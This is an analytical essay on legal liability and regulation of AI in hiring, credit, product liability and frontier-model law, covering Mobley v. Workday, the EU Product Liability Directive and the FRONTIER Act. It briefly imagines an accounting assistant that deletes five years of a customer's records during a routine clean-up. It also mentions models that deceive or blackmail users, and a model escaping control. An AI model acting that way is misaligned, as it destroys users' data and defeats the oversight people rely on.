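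In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court can examine it in private and weigh the two sides' interests.

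The invented credit formula used earlier gave an applicant with two missed payments a 40% probability of default. Sending that applicant the formula would not be enough. The lender would help far more by explaining that with one missed payment the result would have been 23%, which is below its limit of, say, 30%. The applicant could then check whether the second payment was really late. The Court suggested this kind of comparison as a possible explanation.

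A language model makes such comparisons less reliable. The retailer could remove an employment gap from one CV and ask the assistant again for the ten best, but the answer may vary between attempts for no clear reason. The software company may also have replaced the model since. If the retailer kept neither the request nor the answer, it could hardly explain honestly why the assistant left out a particular applicant.

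Article 22 does not seem to have changed since these judgments. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording it, in a package on data law separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and this still appears to be a proposal as of early December 2026. The new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, but a score that a lender follows almost every time could still count as the decision.

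### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a job seeker in the United States, sued Workday, a large supplier of HR software, for discrimination, rather than suing the employers he had applied to. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

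Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed most of the federal case to continue. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given it a traditional part of an employer's job, rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between giving this job to a person and giving it to software.

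She tested Workday's argument on a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the vendor couldn't be liable as their agent, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

Lin also explained that a vendor is not an agent if its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Examples are a spreadsheet in which an employer sorts workers by date of birth and filters out those over forty, and the email program that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

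The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it found workers for employers, and his claim of intentional discrimination, for lack of facts about Workday's intentions. The judge allowed the claim of "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose, to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order establishes that a vendor can be liable as an agent but doesn't establish that Workday's software discriminates.

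It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to a general office assistant. When the retailer's HR officer asks for the ten best CVs, the assistant performs the same function as Workday's tools allegedly did. But agency normally rests on an agreement, and a software company whose terms forbid use in hiring could deny that it agreed to act for the retailer. Applicants could still sue the retailer, which would be liable for its own hiring practices either way, whereas under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules such terms can leave nobody responsible.

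### Finding out whom the software scored

In May 2025, Lin let other applicants join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the collective as people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person for hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

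At this preliminary stage, the weight each employer gave the result doesn't matter, because the alleged injury is that older applicants had to compete on unequal terms. An employer in New York City can avoid the city's hiring law by treating a score as one factor among several, but doing so would not have kept its applicants out of this collective.

However, the collective excludes anyone whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen. In that case, Lin reasoned, Workday would be no different from the maker of the spreadsheet. So although the statute doesn't mention AI, the court defined the group of claimants by whether AI had processed their applications. A vendor's liability as an agent depends on what it contributed beyond the customer's instructions, and a trained model is an obvious sign of such a contribution. It will be harder to classify a program in which the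 vendor trains the model and the employer sets the weight of each factor.

In 2026, the judge mostly ruled against Workday on the scope of the law. She held in March that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports, and refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she allowed people who live and applied for jobs outside California to pursue claims under California law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs may argue that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday replies that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

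The plaintiffs have had much less success getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a ruling of May 2026 that let Workday keep its bias tests confidential. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday also didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of these employers had told the plaintiffs to get the applicant data from Workday.

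The court looked again in July and reached the same result. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the data sits on Workday's servers, but in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. Strydom concludes that employers can't count on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions and will need their own evidence. PYMNTS, summarising a law firm's analysis, notes that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits. That may be of little use for the age claim, because Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include anyone's age.

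By late 2026 the case had grown, but no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that in September the plaintiffs asked to represent Black applicants and other groups in a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

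According to Workday, 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the applicants described the same outcomes from both groups, either a rejection or silence. This is Workday's argument rather than a finding, but if the count is right, more than four-fifths of those employers weren't using the features, and even applicants who felt strongly enough to sue couldn't tell which employers were. Experts cited by Claims Journal think this difficulty is one reason there have been so few lawsuits over AI in hiring.

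### Software as a product

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

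Claimants have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

The directive also deals directly with bought-in components and updates, which cause much difficulty under the EU AI Act. The maker of a defective component, which can be software, is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an update substantially modifies a product, the result counts as a new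 product, which could bring some older programs under the directive.

Suppose a software company sells an accounting program to households and small firms, and adds an assistant built on another company's model. A customer who uses the program for the family budget asks the assistant to tidy up duplicate receipts, and it deletes five years of accounts. A data recovery firm charges €900 to restore them.

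The program is a product, and the model is a component even though it runs on the model company's servers. The directive treats the destruction or corruption of data as damage, and the €900 is the cost of repairing it. Deleting the accounts during an ordinary clean-up looks like an "obvious malfunction". If it is one, the court must presume that the program was defective. It must also presume that the defect caused the loss if the damage is typical of such a defect. The companies can try to rebut both presumptions, for example with a log showing that the customer deleted the accounts by hand.

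Who has to pay depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who probably owes the customer the €900 |
|---|---|
| A defective new version of the model ignored the program's instruction to keep originals | Software company and model company, each for the whole sum |
| The program let the assistant delete files without asking the customer | Software company; the model company can blame the program's design |
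| The faulty model was free and open-source, from a hobbyist with no commercial activity | Software company only |
| The customer had a free backup | Nobody, because there is no loss to repair |

In the first row, the customer can claim the whole sum from either company, but not twice, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. The software company can't exclude its liability to the customer in its terms of service. The customer is in a much better position than a start-up trying to negotiate for documents with its model supplier, because the customer doesn't need to know which company made the mistake.

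A less obvious fault would be harder to prove. Suppose the assistant changes the amounts in 3% of the entries instead of deleting any, and the customer notices a year later. The errors could be the customer's own typing mistakes. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of the assistant's changes and the dates of model updates. If a company fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the customer only has to show that a defect or its role in the loss is likely.

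However, few people would hire a lawyer and a software expert over €900. A group action by a consumer organisation is more realistic, especially if one update damaged thousands of customers' accounts.

The directive excludes several harms that an accounting program can cause. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, so a self-employed translator who keeps household and business accounts in one file couldn't claim for damage to that file. The retailer can't claim for damage to its own books because only natural persons can claim. If the assistant gives bad tax advice and the customer overpays by €2,000, the directive doesn't compensate that purely financial loss on its own. It doesn't compensate discrimination on its own either, so the rejected job applicants can't use it. The Commission had proposed a companion directive to make other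 AI harms easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What AI-specific records add

General law is hard to evade by changing the technology. A lender that replaces a neural network with logistic regression, or with a formula written by its staff, is in the same position under the SCHUFA judgment if it still follows the score almost every time. Having a person make the final decision may not fully protect the supplier either. SCHUFA came under Article 22 even though banks made the loan decisions, and Workday has had to defend itself for more than three years even though it maintains that its customers choose whom to reject.

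But a court usually hears of a harmful feature only after it has harmed someone. A large award might persuade other vendors to test their software before release, and the prospect of one may already do so. That effect is unreliable while a leading case takes this long, and a vendor has less to fear from a bad test result if its lawyers can keep it confidential. Liability also works poorly when each person loses little or never learns of the loss, as is the case for most job applicants whom a program ranks just below the cutoff.

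The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act would fill some of these gaps from December 2027. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help choose among applicants must tell them so, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them. The provider must check its data for bias and describe its testing in the technical documentation. In a case like Mobley's, an applicant could then start with a notice and a log rather than the timing of an email.

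A company may also find it harder to withhold records from a claimant if the law requires it to keep them. The Californian judge protected Workday's tests partly because the company had made them for its lawyers and had not given the data to a regulator. A vendor could hardly say the same of compulsory documentation. The Act doesn't let applicants demand this documentation directly, but a court could order a company to produce it, and an equality body can obtain it through the market surveillance authority. In claims for physical harm or lost data, a breach of mandatory safety requirements can also lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive, if the requirements were meant to prevent that kind of damage.

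The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the periods legal claims can cover. The collective action in Mobley includes applications from 2020, and the Product Liability Directive gives people three years to sue from the time they know of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. An employer that deletes its logs after seven months may comply with the Act but destroy the best evidence for a later claim.

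None of these records are required if the system isn't high-risk. The accounting assistant has no listed use, so the customer has to rely on whatever log the software company chose to keep. The retailer's office assistant may not be high-risk either. In that case, an applicant it passed over could still sue for discrimination or invoke Article 22, but might have no notice or log to start from.

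## Proposals to regulate uses, models or companies

General law mostly applies after harm has occurred, while the EU AI Act and Colorado's law are meant to apply earlier by attaching duties to sensitive uses such as hiring. Some critics would focus regulation on the most powerful models or the companies that train them, and others want no AI-specific law.

Three harms show how much depends on this choice:

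- A recruitment platform's match score ranks older applicants too low.
- An AI summary of a patient's file leaves out a penicillin allergy, and the doctor prescribes penicillin.
- A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can give expert help in making a biological weapon.

### Rules for uses

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), which argues that governments have long regulated how people use a technology rather than how engineers build it. Lawmakers don't regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who use them to break the law are still liable. Similarly, attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special law dictates how to make hammers.

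Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices, and to train prosecutors to handle AI cases. He argues that any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and that rules on how to build models would mainly help large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers to compliance when a start-up can't.

Building AI into general-purpose software affects two kinds of use regulation differently. Perault mostly uses "regulating use" to mean punishing harmful conduct, and a prosecutor in a fraud case needn't settle whether the fraudster's software was an AI system. The EU AI Act and Colorado's law impose duties on a business before anyone is hurt, based on what it uses the software for. Those duties can prevent harm, but only if the business notices that it is using AI, which is difficult when the AI is added in an update.

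A person who attacks someone with a hammer is a poor comparison for an employer whose software gives job applicants biased match scores. The attacker means to cause harm, whereas the employer may only have switched on a feature whose bias came from the vendor's training data. The law also holds toolmakers responsible for defects, such as a hammer head that flies off. Criminal law can punish someone who uses AI to make a weapon, but it may not deter a person who is willing to die.

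In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on large AI models that the governor later vetoed. In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) traced the bill's definition of a model to older definitions that all described systems. He argued that the bill should cover systems instead, because nobody can reasonably guarantee a model's safety before it is part of a system.

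The medical summary supports this view, since tests of the model alone would not find a fault in the program that uses it. The same model might report the allergy in one hospital's program and miss it in another's, because the second program sends it only the last ten pages of the file.

Howard concedes that rules for systems would stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident, but not someone who obtains the model to cause harm. Lawmakers would have to choose between keeping large models inside a few big companies and accepting that bad actors will have them too. A supporter of model rules can agree that no one can guarantee a model's safety and still want models tested, just as a chemical company can test whether a solvent is toxic without being able to guarantee the safety of every product that contains it.

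### Whether use rules are lighter

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that use rules may burden AI development more than model rules do, because use rules cover many more people and activities. People who favour use rules often assume that they burden development less.

Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that small steps towards a decision counted. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description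 with a language model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as the employer in this example, although they say the bill exempted small businesses. Their point still holds for larger employers, and it is stronger when AI is built into general-purpose software, because one update can give every customer of an office suite a new use to assess. If 100,000 employers had the same assistant and each spent 20 hours on an assessment, they would spend two million hours in total. Five model developers, each with 50 full-time safety staff, would together spend about 450,000 hours a year.

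But employers would spend their two million hours examining how they choose applicants, while developers would spend none of their hours on that. Lawmakers can also write narrower use rules than those in the Texas bill. For instance, a shop could meet nearly all the requirements of Colorado's 2026 law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use rules may be justified, and leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Their objection is more convincing for frontier risks. If a model tends to deceive or blackmail its users, it probably acquired that tendency during training, and an employer filling in an impact assessment is unlikely to detect it.

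### Rules for models

Thousands of products may depend on a few models, so rules for those models can reach a lot of software at once. The EU, for example, sets duties for models with systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowing employees, according to Center Forward (2026).

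Supporters like this approach because a few developers do the compliance work and everyone else is free to use the technology. Building AI into other software strengthens their case when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so can every office suite and phone app that calls it. The developer can train the model once to refuse such requests. Otherwise, 500 software companies would each have to build a filter, and some would do it badly.

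Rules on models do much less about the match score, which may come from a small model or logistic regression, far below any compute threshold. They could reveal that a model is generally weak at summarising long files, but not that a program sends it only ten pages. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, raised this problem when EU governments proposed putting duties such as risk management on general-purpose models. A developer can improve a language model in general, but can't guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased for customers with uses as different as grading essays and searching legal documents.

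Training compute is also a rough guide to dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which gives better answers when it uses more computing time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in SB 1047. The software around a model adds to its abilities, and dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A finished product could therefore pose a serious risk even if every model inside it is below the threshold.

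The usual defence is that lawmakers need some proxy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that nobody has found a better model property to use. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for it.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to developers based on their spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing or training broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. The threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups, which addresses Perault's concern about them.

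The law would then cover the company's risky activities as a whole, including how it tests models, uses them internally, protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI in a cloud product is more like the bank's product than like a pill, since its maker can change it at any time, while a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

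This approach avoids some of the boundary questions that embedding AI in other software raises in the EU. Regulators wouldn't have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer could draw the lines between its models and systems as it liked, as long as it published a current document describing how everything it offers the public should behave. It might also have to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, whether they came from a new model or from new software around an old one.

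But the company that puts a model into a product often didn't train it. The sample wording probably wouldn't cover an office software company that spends $2.8 billion a year on renting models and building features around them, but only $200 million on training. A ten-person start-up that sells match scores to hundreds of employers would fall far below the threshold. Even a covered company could have an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks and still sell a biased match score.

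In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht also prefers rules for developers and other "inputs", such as computing power, to rules for each product. This is partly because the general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to criminals, so a regulator who looks at only one use can't weigh the benefits against the harms. Product rules also miss models that a developer uses only internally. Leicht openly accepts that regulating inputs would leave some preventable harms, including scams, in the near future. Those harms would fall on people like the rejected applicants.

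A developer might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, though they suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think rules for companies would be necessary, because the most advanced developers would continue to pose their own risks.

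### A bill that mixes models and companies

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill from July 2026, combines a model threshold with company thresholds. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

| Developer | Trigger | Added duties |
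|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
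| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed outside body for ongoing assessment |

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) partly accounts for models being built into other software. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to combine with their own software, so it would have to publish its report by the time an office suite begins to use the model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions. A total suspension could suddenly disable features in thousands of products. But the Secretary could limit the order to particular purposes or channels, so a hospital might keep its summary tool while the developer fixed a risk of cyberattacks.

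The mixture also brings back some of the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Officials would have to define when a modification is substantial. They could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. The bill counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, so it is not entirely clear whether a software company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model would itself become a frontier developer. The European Commission addresses this question with its one-third test.

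The bill wouldn't help the patient with the allergy. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. If the summary program seriously harmed one patient in each of 200 hospitals, the total would be four times the threshold, but these would be 200 separate incidents, none of a listed kind.

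### No law specific to AI

*AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, an Andreessen Horowitz podcast (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), discusses why existing laws may already deal with many of the risks attributed to AI. Sinofsky sees no need for separate AI rules because the law already regulates software as part of whatever it goes into. Sinofsky also thinks governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, which could hold back innovation. Bianca Wylie told a Canadian parliamentary committee that legislators didn't regulate mathematics, statistics, databases or general software as such, and that she doesn't think the software industry did badly without such rules (openparliament.ca).

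This approach has an advantage for embedded AI, because nobody has to find the AI before the law applies. A hospital, for example, has to take care of its patients whether a doctor or a program summarised the file. But violations can be hard to prove, as the long lawsuit against Workday shows.

Sinofsky's principle also works less well for general assistants than for software with one purpose. Software in a heart monitor has to meet the rules for heart monitors, but a doctor might summarise a file with an assistant built into an office suite, and no comparable safety law covers office suites.

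A frontier model's ability to help with weapons doesn't belong to any ordinary product sector either. Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I* quotes Ian Betteridge's reply to a later Sinofsky post. Betteridge objected that almost no field of research is completely unregulated, and that nobody can run an experimental nuclear reactor wherever they like. Sinofsky's supporters could answer that governments understood reactors better than they now understand AI. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weak reason not to require developers to report what they find. Betteridge's comparison is fair for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but not for a button that summarizes text.

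### Combining the proposals

The four approaches mostly address different problems:

| | Biased match score | Faulty medical summary | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rules | Yes, if someone notices the use | Yes, if the rules cover this medical use | Mostly after the harm |
| Model rules | Rarely | Only for faults in the model itself | Yes, above the threshold |
| Frontier company rules | No | No | Yes, at the largest developers |
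| General law | Yes, if the applicant can prove it | Yes, after an injury | Mostly after the harm |

A recruitment platform built on a frontier model could be subject to all of these proposals. The model's developer would check it for dangerous capabilities, the platform's vendor would test the ranking for bias, the employer would explain rejections to applicants, and a court could compensate anyone the employer wrongly rejected. Each party could do its task if they shared information with each other, which the EU requires to some extent.

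The Carnegie paper allows for such a combination, since Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company rules to be the only rules on AI. The proposals still differ on when to intervene. Perault and Sinofsky would mostly wait until somebody breaks an existing law. Ball and Ramakrishnan would supervise the largest developers before harm occurs but are wary of doing the same to ordinary businesses, while the EU AI Act provides for early supervision of both groups. For the match score, the case for acting early depends on whether lawsuits can find and correct the bias, and so far they have been slow. For the weapon, waiting is much harder to defend because the first case could be catastrophic.

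The proposals also compete for political support and regulators' time. Leicht warns that political support for AI rules is limited, and that using it to regulate products could leave too little for addressing the gravest risks. Even if a legislature passes compatible laws on both, regulators with few technical staff can't examine frontier models and hiring software equally thoroughly, so the order of priorities still matters.

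### Handing over the model

Engler proposed another way to make rules on AI use work when a company builds on somebody else's model. Anyone who supplies a model for hiring, medicine, education, finance or another high-risk use would have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation on its data and training, so that the company building the product could take full responsibility for it.

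A company that calls a model on the developer's servers can send test questions, but it can't look inside the model or alter it freely, and it pays by the amount of data it sends. For example, a vendor comparing a model's scores for 50,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's age, would pay for 100,000 requests and might have to pay again after every update. With its own copy of the model, the vendor could run the test as often as its computers allowed, and the model wouldn't change until the vendor replaced it.

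Engler's rule would apply to every pre-trained model put to a high-risk use, so the law wouldn't need to define general-purpose AI. The rule suits a specialist hiring vendor much better than the retailer, which has neither the staff to examine a large model nor the hardware to run one.

The proposal conflicts with frontier safety rules. Once a developer has given copies of a model to hundreds of hiring and medical companies, it can't reliably keep the model from criminals or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect unpublished model weights (the parameters) from unauthorised transfer. In 2022, when the models in question included GPT-3, Engler admitted that handing models over would probably make misuse "mildly worse". The added risk would be much greater with a model that could help make a biological weapon.

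For hiring and medicine, a compromise seems possible. A vendor could use a smaller model that is safe to hand over, or the developer could let the vendor test a fixed version of a frontier model thoroughly on secure servers. The second option would give the vendor less independence than Engler wanted, but it would still allow the test with 100,000 CVs if the developer didn't charge too much.

### Federal bills and state rules on use

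US states can combine these approaches only if federal law allows it. Congress can override ("preempt") state laws, and the technology industry has often complained about having to follow different rules in different states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most of the 2026 proposals are narrower, but they differ in how they treat rules on AI use.

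The White House's recommendations of March 2026 pose the clearest threat to such rules. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while preserving some state authority. Companies have already criticised Colorado's rules heavily, so some would probably argue that the state's requirement to explain the software's role in a rejection is such a burden.

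In June, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members published a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Colorado's duties on employers and New York City's hiring law would therefore have survived.

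But the line between development and use isn't always clear. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace part of a California law on watermarking AI content, although people meet that content when they use a product. A state law requiring vendors to test hiring models for bias during training could also be hard to classify, because its purpose would be fair hiring but vendors would have to comply while developing the model.

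Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum requirements set by state laws into a federal maximum. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic frontier risks. The provision targets laws such as California's SB 53 and similar ones in New York and Illinois. It expressly allows general laws, rules on businesses that deploy or use AI, and laws that protect children. Trahan's office says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed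 the earlier version, now supports the bill. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objects to the loss of state safeguards, and its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

This division is sensible for embedded AI. Model developers would have one set of national rules on catastrophic risk, while states could still protect people whom a shop rejects because of a match score. But a state that thought the federal rules for frontier models were too weak could not add its own on the same subjects.

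LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. Senators from both parties were meanwhile drafting a separate bill that would make frontier developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that this draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether "state AI laws" included rules on hiring and lending. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

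Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House in November, their own AI framework would probably replace the bipartisan plan as the basis for federal law.
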